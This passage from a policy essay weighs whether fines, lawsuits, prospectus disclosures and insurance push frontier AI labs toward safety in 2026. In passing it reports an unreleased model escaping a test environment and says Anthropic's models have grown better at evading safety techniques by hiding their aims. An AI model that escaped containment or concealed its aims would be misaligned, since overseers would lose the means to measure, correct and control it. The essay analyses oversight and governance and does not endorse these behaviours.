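The state had already tried to influence OpenAI's priorities by agreement. In October 2025, Bonta announced that his office had accepted OpenAI's new corporate structure in return for concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later he accused the company of repeatedly putting growth ahead of safety. If he is right, the concession had little effect on how OpenAI tested its models.

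European regulators are examining Anthropic as well. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Reuters reported (December 2026), citing Bloomberg. By mid-October it had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The timing may also complicate any fine, since the break-in happened in July and the Commission could not impose fines until August.

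Anthropic and OpenAI are under scrutiny partly because they disclosed their failures, which gives other developers a reason to stay silent. Requiring every developer to report incidents, including near misses, would weaken that reason, provided someone could detect the ones they left out.

### What changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

The order of events shows which changes the investigations could have caused.

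| Date in 2026 | Change | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment in a separate incident | No announced California investigation |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and added monitoring | No announced California investigation; EU fines had just become possible |
| August 22 | OpenAI had called for a stronger SB 53 | No announced California investigation |
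| October 15 | Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work inside the company | California had subpoenaed OpenAI; the EU was reportedly questioning both companies |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators | California was investigating OpenAI and sued it on November 16 |

OpenAI made its most expensive known change, the August slowdown, before California acted. The start of EU fines probably didn't cause the slowdown either, because Anthropic became subject to them on the same day as OpenAI and did not slow down.

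OpenAI's call for a stronger law is harder to interpret. The company had opposed SB 53 before the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but afterward said it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Supporting an amendment commits a company to little unless legislators pass it, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible that month. But the change of position also makes commercial sense, because OpenAI had just accepted a delay and a stricter law would impose similar burdens on its rivals.

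In October, California lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a comprehensive set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, and New York has already adopted much of the law's text.

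### Evaluators inside the labs

Legal pressure could most plausibly have influenced the changes of October and November. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared the METR employees to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove narrow pieces of sensitive information from them. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

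OpenAI followed about a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works on topics agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company had to let outside evaluators work inside it. SB 53 only requires a developer's framework to describe how it uses them. Anthropic moved first, although California had sued neither company and had subpoenaed only OpenAI. If Anthropic acted because it saw OpenAI being investigated, that is general deterrence. It could also have been responding to its own containment failures, or trying to show customers and staff that it was more trustworthy than OpenAI. OpenAI also had several reasons to act. It was under investigation, it needed to repair its reputation, and its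 main competitor had just set a standard.

The arrangements create risks for the companies, even if the money involved is small. Outsiders with access to internal systems may find failures that managers would rather not publish, and their reports could become evidence in court. In Burnat and Davidson's model, audits that the vendor does not control push it to prevent harm instead of just looking careful. Independent access could also settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own tests.

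METR and the other evaluators have less secure access than bank examiners do. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away when it dislikes their findings. The evaluators have access only by agreement with the companies they evaluate, and a developer under commercial pressure could narrow that access or let the agreement lapse. Doing so would not break SB 53 unless the developer's framework promised otherwise.

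## Whether the penalties are large, likely and quick enough to matter to an AI lab

If Anthropic promised in its safety framework to let outside evaluators into the company and then shut them out, California could fine it up to $1 million under SB 53. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### The largest possible fines

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). At that pace, it would bring in $68 billion a year.

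| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 to 23 minutes |
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | About a second |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer risks the SB 53 fine if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million. What the law counts as a catastrophe can start at $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the largest fine for not following a framework meant to prevent one. Victims could still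 sue for the damage under ordinary liability law.

Lawmakers in both states had considered larger fines. California reduced its maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had wanted $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The cuts made little difference to Anthropic, which takes in $30 million in less than four hours. They matter more to a developer with revenue just above $500 million, the threshold above which both laws apply in full. For that company, $30 million is 6 percent of annual revenue and $3 million is 0.6 percent.

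The fine for each violation of the unfair competition law is small, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court in California's case against OpenAI counted each of the roughly 80 testing incidents once, the total would be about $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a hypothetical million Californians who had read a misleading assurance about safety, the total would be $2.5 billion. A lab's lawyers may therefore find this old law harder to dismiss than SB 53.

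Only the EU's maximum fine grows with the company's revenue. Three percent of $68 billion is about $2 billion. But the AI Act bases the maximum on turnover from the preceding financial year, and Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year at that earlier pace would bring in $5.6 billion, which would make the maximum about $170 million. For a company growing this fast, the maximum rises steeply if the Commission takes an extra year to decide.

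### What a small chance of paying does

Few labs would expect to pay the maximum fine, or to pay it soon. The next table starts from the $2 billion figure and shows the fine's present value to a manager who discounts future costs at 10 percent a year.

| Chance of paying the maximum | Expected cost if paid now | Expected cost if paid in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2,040 million | $1,267 million |
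| 10 percent | $204 million | $127 million |
| 1 percent | $20 million | $13 million |

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on research computing (an invented figure). A 10 percent chance of an immediate maximum fine would justify moving about one more percentage point of that spending, or $200 million, to safety, and only if doing so eliminated the risk of the fine.

Delay could cost the lab more than the fine. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a two-week pause had delayed all of that growth by two weeks, revenue would have been about 6 percent lower, or $4 billion over a year at the third-quarter pace. That is a high estimate, because customers would have kept finding new uses for the existing models. Still, it is twice the maximum EU fine, and the lab would lose the money whether or not a regulator noticed a violation.

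The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026), which is a stronger penalty than the fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, another invented figure, a complete block would cost the company $37 million a day, and the losses would exceed the maximum fine in about eight weeks.

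### How likely enforcement is

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The European Commission was still preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and New York's law had not taken effect. A few months without penalties is much weaker evidence of lax enforcement than the FDA's record of collecting no fines for missing trial results since 2007.

California sued fairly quickly, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, but a final judgment could take years. Italy's data protection authority took 19 months after blocking ChatGPT to fine OpenAI €15 million, and a court annulled the fine 16 months later. Managers who expect similar delays and reversals elsewhere have good reason to give a possible fine much less weight than its size suggests.

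Regulators also have to learn that something went wrong. Outsiders can verify little of what a developer discloses about its data, so Shen and colleagues think pressure to check may have to come from consumers, workers or suppliers who know that a disclosure is false. Promises about internal safeguards are probably just as hard to check from outside. Yet California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A contractor who tests a lab's models could therefore see a violation but have less protection than an employee for reporting it.

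According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents starting in January 2027, and the attorney general must publish one too. The office will combine the incidents and leave out names, so outsiders will be able to follow the industry's total but not tell whether a particular lab changed after a threat of enforcement.

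New York may be better placed to enforce its law. The new office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and that department already supervises banks and insurers. Only the attorney general can sue, but courts may issue injunctions as well as fines, according to Skadden. For a large lab, a court order to change how it tests models would be far more serious than a $3 million fine.

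### Federal pressure on state laws

State enforcement also depends on whether the state laws survive. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. New York's governor still signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months later.

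The order can still weaken deterrence before any court rules. If a lab sees a 10 percent chance of a state penalty should the law survive, and an even chance that it will survive, the lab's chance of paying falls to 5 percent. Laws that don't single out AI are probably safer from this kind of challenge, which gives states another reason to use them, as California did against OpenAI.

The federal government has also penalized an AI lab for a safety restriction. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided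 appeals panel upheld the label in September. A lab deciding whether to restrict its models now has to weigh possible punishment for restricting them too much as well as too little. The dispute is about who may use the models and for what, so it doesn't show that the government would punish ordinary testing.

### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

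A halt would cost the labs far more than any fine in the table above. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 1 percent chance of losing half a year's revenue is an expected loss of $340 million, more than the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of the maximum EU fine. Existing models would keep earning money during a halt, so the loss would probably be smaller at first. Because the nonprofits are private claimants, they also have to show that the conduct cost them money or property.

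A threat this large may still do little for safety, because it gives a lab a reason to be careful only if careful labs are less likely to lose in court. The nonprofits object to frontier development itself, so a lab could double its safety staff and still face the same order to halt. Better safeguards might persuade a judge that a halt was unnecessary, or lead to a settlement with safety conditions, but these are less direct incentives than a rule that lets a lab continue once it has met a standard.

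Unlike a case against a single company, the suit could halt five of the leading American developers at once, so none of them would fall behind the others, although Chinese labs would carry on. But because the nonprofits use executives' public warnings as evidence, lawyers at other companies may advise their executives to say less about the risks.

### What SpaceX told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the legal threats it faces, so its filings are rare evidence of what its managers expect. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, prepared its share sale while several governments were investigating Grok.

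Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026) reports that SpaceX's draft prospectus lists possible "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past." The company named the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its regulatory risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX also warned that its looser settings, such as a "spicy" mode for images and an "unhinged" mode for voice, could bring more enforcement and lawsuits.

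SpaceX kept those modes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in March that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still producing sexualized images of actors and pop stars in public. The company had not ignored the threat, since it had restricted some features and put some behind a paywall, but it apparently judged that the remaining legal risk was worth taking.

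The money SpaceX set aside is the clearest sign of what it expected to pay. At the end of 2025, it had reserved about $530 million for lawsuits, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). In its first quarterly report, in August, SpaceX gave a figure of $354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, 2026, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*). It may have paid some claims in the meantime or lowered its estimates.

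Neither figure equals the cost of the Grok scandal. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, describes disputes over privacy and patents as well as deepfakes. A reserve also leaves out losses that a company considers possible but not probable, or can't estimate, which would include most government bans. The larger reserve was only 0.7 percent of the $75 billion SpaceX raised by selling shares in June. An expected loss of that size gives managers a reason to hire lawyers and adjust a product, but little reason to give it up.

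### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. The company warned that its views on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The warning suggests that its managers think governments may punish a lab for its safety positions, and the Pentagon dispute gives them grounds for that worry.

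Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan). Regulators depend largely on the developer's own measurements, so such a decline would make violations harder to prove. Enforcement could then become less likely as the models become more dangerous.

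None of this shows how the company behaves. Reuters points out that US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and that disclosure helps protect them if investors later sue. Shareholders may sue over a risk the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over one it listed needlessly, so its lawyers list almost every risk, whether or not the company expects it. Food makers had the same incentive when they added sesame to their labels.

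A long prospectus can still leave things out. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's prospectus didn't mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote so much about risks to shareholders and so little about risks to the public, and he wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus on public risks. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so the imbalance is weak evidence that Anthropic neglects everyone else.

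A prospectus can make a company look less careful than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. He also reads the document as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, while keeping its commitment to outside evaluators. Investors would welcome both messages, so it is hard to tell how much they reflect the company's plans.

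If a fine hurt Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, they could sell their shares but could hardly replace the managers. After the share sale, a company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Anthropic's legal form also requires its directors to balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. This arrangement weakens one way penalties usually reach executives, but it also lets executives spend money on safety that other investors might refuse to spend.

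### Whether a lab could pay for a catastrophe

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether each AI developer could survive a bill for $20 billion, his estimate of the most that insurers would cover. The answer surprised him, because he had expected the main problem at frontier labs to be that they were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owed. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive it, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought that many smaller startups could not. The answer for OpenAI and Anthropic was uncertain, because each would have had to raise new money from investors in the middle of a disaster.

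In 2025, Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, enough to pay a $20 billion bill six times over. It also had roughly $800 billion in future computing commitments, so not all of that money would be available to victims. Even so, Anthropic no longer looks judgment-proof for the kind of harm Trout considered.

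That conclusion depends on the size of the harm. Anthropic's cash would just about cover the damage from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, but the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States more than 120 times as much. Even a rich lab would be judgment-proof after a disaster on that scale, because it couldn't pay the full damages.

Trout argues more generally that labs' limited ability to pay isn't the largest distortion. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share matters more, because it rewards labs for fixing frequent faults, such as invented facts, but not for research on rare catastrophes.

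Trout's argument rests on incentives and a thought experiment, with some supporting evidence. He cites reports that leading labs rushed tests for dangerous abilities or finished them after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers said safety research should get more priority. Fewer chose "much more" priority when the question's examples included biased decisions as well as catastrophic risks. He infers that catastrophic risks are more neglected, but the survey recorded researchers' opinions, and labs' spending could follow a different pattern.

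### What insurance covers

Insurers could give labs some of the missing incentive to be careful by charging careless labs more. A lab may already have separate policies for faulty software and bad advice, for physical injuries, and for cyberattacks. Brokers told Trout and other researchers that these policies would probably cover most AI harms seen so far, including false statements and copyright violations. But few of the policies mention AI, and more insurers have begun to exclude it.

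Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the total payment for a single mistake, so if the limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them. An insurer with so little at stake has no reason to send engineers into a lab to look for catastrophic risks.

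Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity, Nolan reports. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion more than they owe, so they could not have paid for a second pandemic.

Trout therefore argues against requiring labs to buy ordinary insurance, which would mostly cover small accidents that competition already discourages. He would require insurance only for catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialized insurer that the major developers jointly own. Each developer would then stand to lose money from the others' mistakes, and the insurer could afford its own safety experts. He would not let a lab be the sole owner of its insurer, because the lab would then be inspecting itself. No government has tried this with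 AI, and an insurer owned by the labs might charge them too little.

### Whether safety spending follows enforcement

If penalties were large and likely enough to matter, safety budgets should rise when the threat of enforcement grows. Testing this requires comparable budget figures from the same company before and after the threat. The published figures are far from enough to do this.

| Date | Company | Figure | Enforcement at the time |
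|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over four years | No law on frontier models |
| After 2023 | OpenAI | 1 to 2 percent of compute for its safety team, according to Arbel | No law made the promise binding |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | About 6 percent of research and development compute, in one week | SB 53 in force; EU fines weeks away |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute for the work it covered | EU fines newly possible; California had not announced an investigation |

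Arbel's figure is for one team at OpenAI, while the Anthropic figure covers safety work across Anthropic, so the middle two rows don't show a rise from 2 to 6 percent as the laws arrived. The August figure has a different basis from both.

OpenAI made its 2023 compute promise voluntarily and later disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute. Suppose the promised compute was worth $200 million, an invented figure, and OpenAI delivered a tenth of it. The company would have freed $180 million for other work. If a lab put the same promise in its safety framework today and broke it, the fine for one SB 53 violation would be at most $1 million. Embarrassment in front of staff and customers would deter the lab more than the fine, but it was evidently not enough in OpenAI's case.

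Data on staffing are even scarcer, as no frontier lab publishes a regular count of its safety researchers that outsiders could compare with the dates of lawsuits and laws. The best example of effort rising after enforcement is still the growth of Meta's privacy staff after its 2019 settlement. But Meta had already been punished, the payment was a sizable share of a year's revenue, and a government order specified what it had to build. None of these conditions applies to a frontier lab that fears SB 53.

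Anthropic's 6 percent could start a useful series if the company repeats the measurement with the same definitions. The METR staff now working there could check how it sorts its computing jobs. A figure from OpenAI, measured the same way, would allow a comparison of a lab that California has sued with one that it hasn't.
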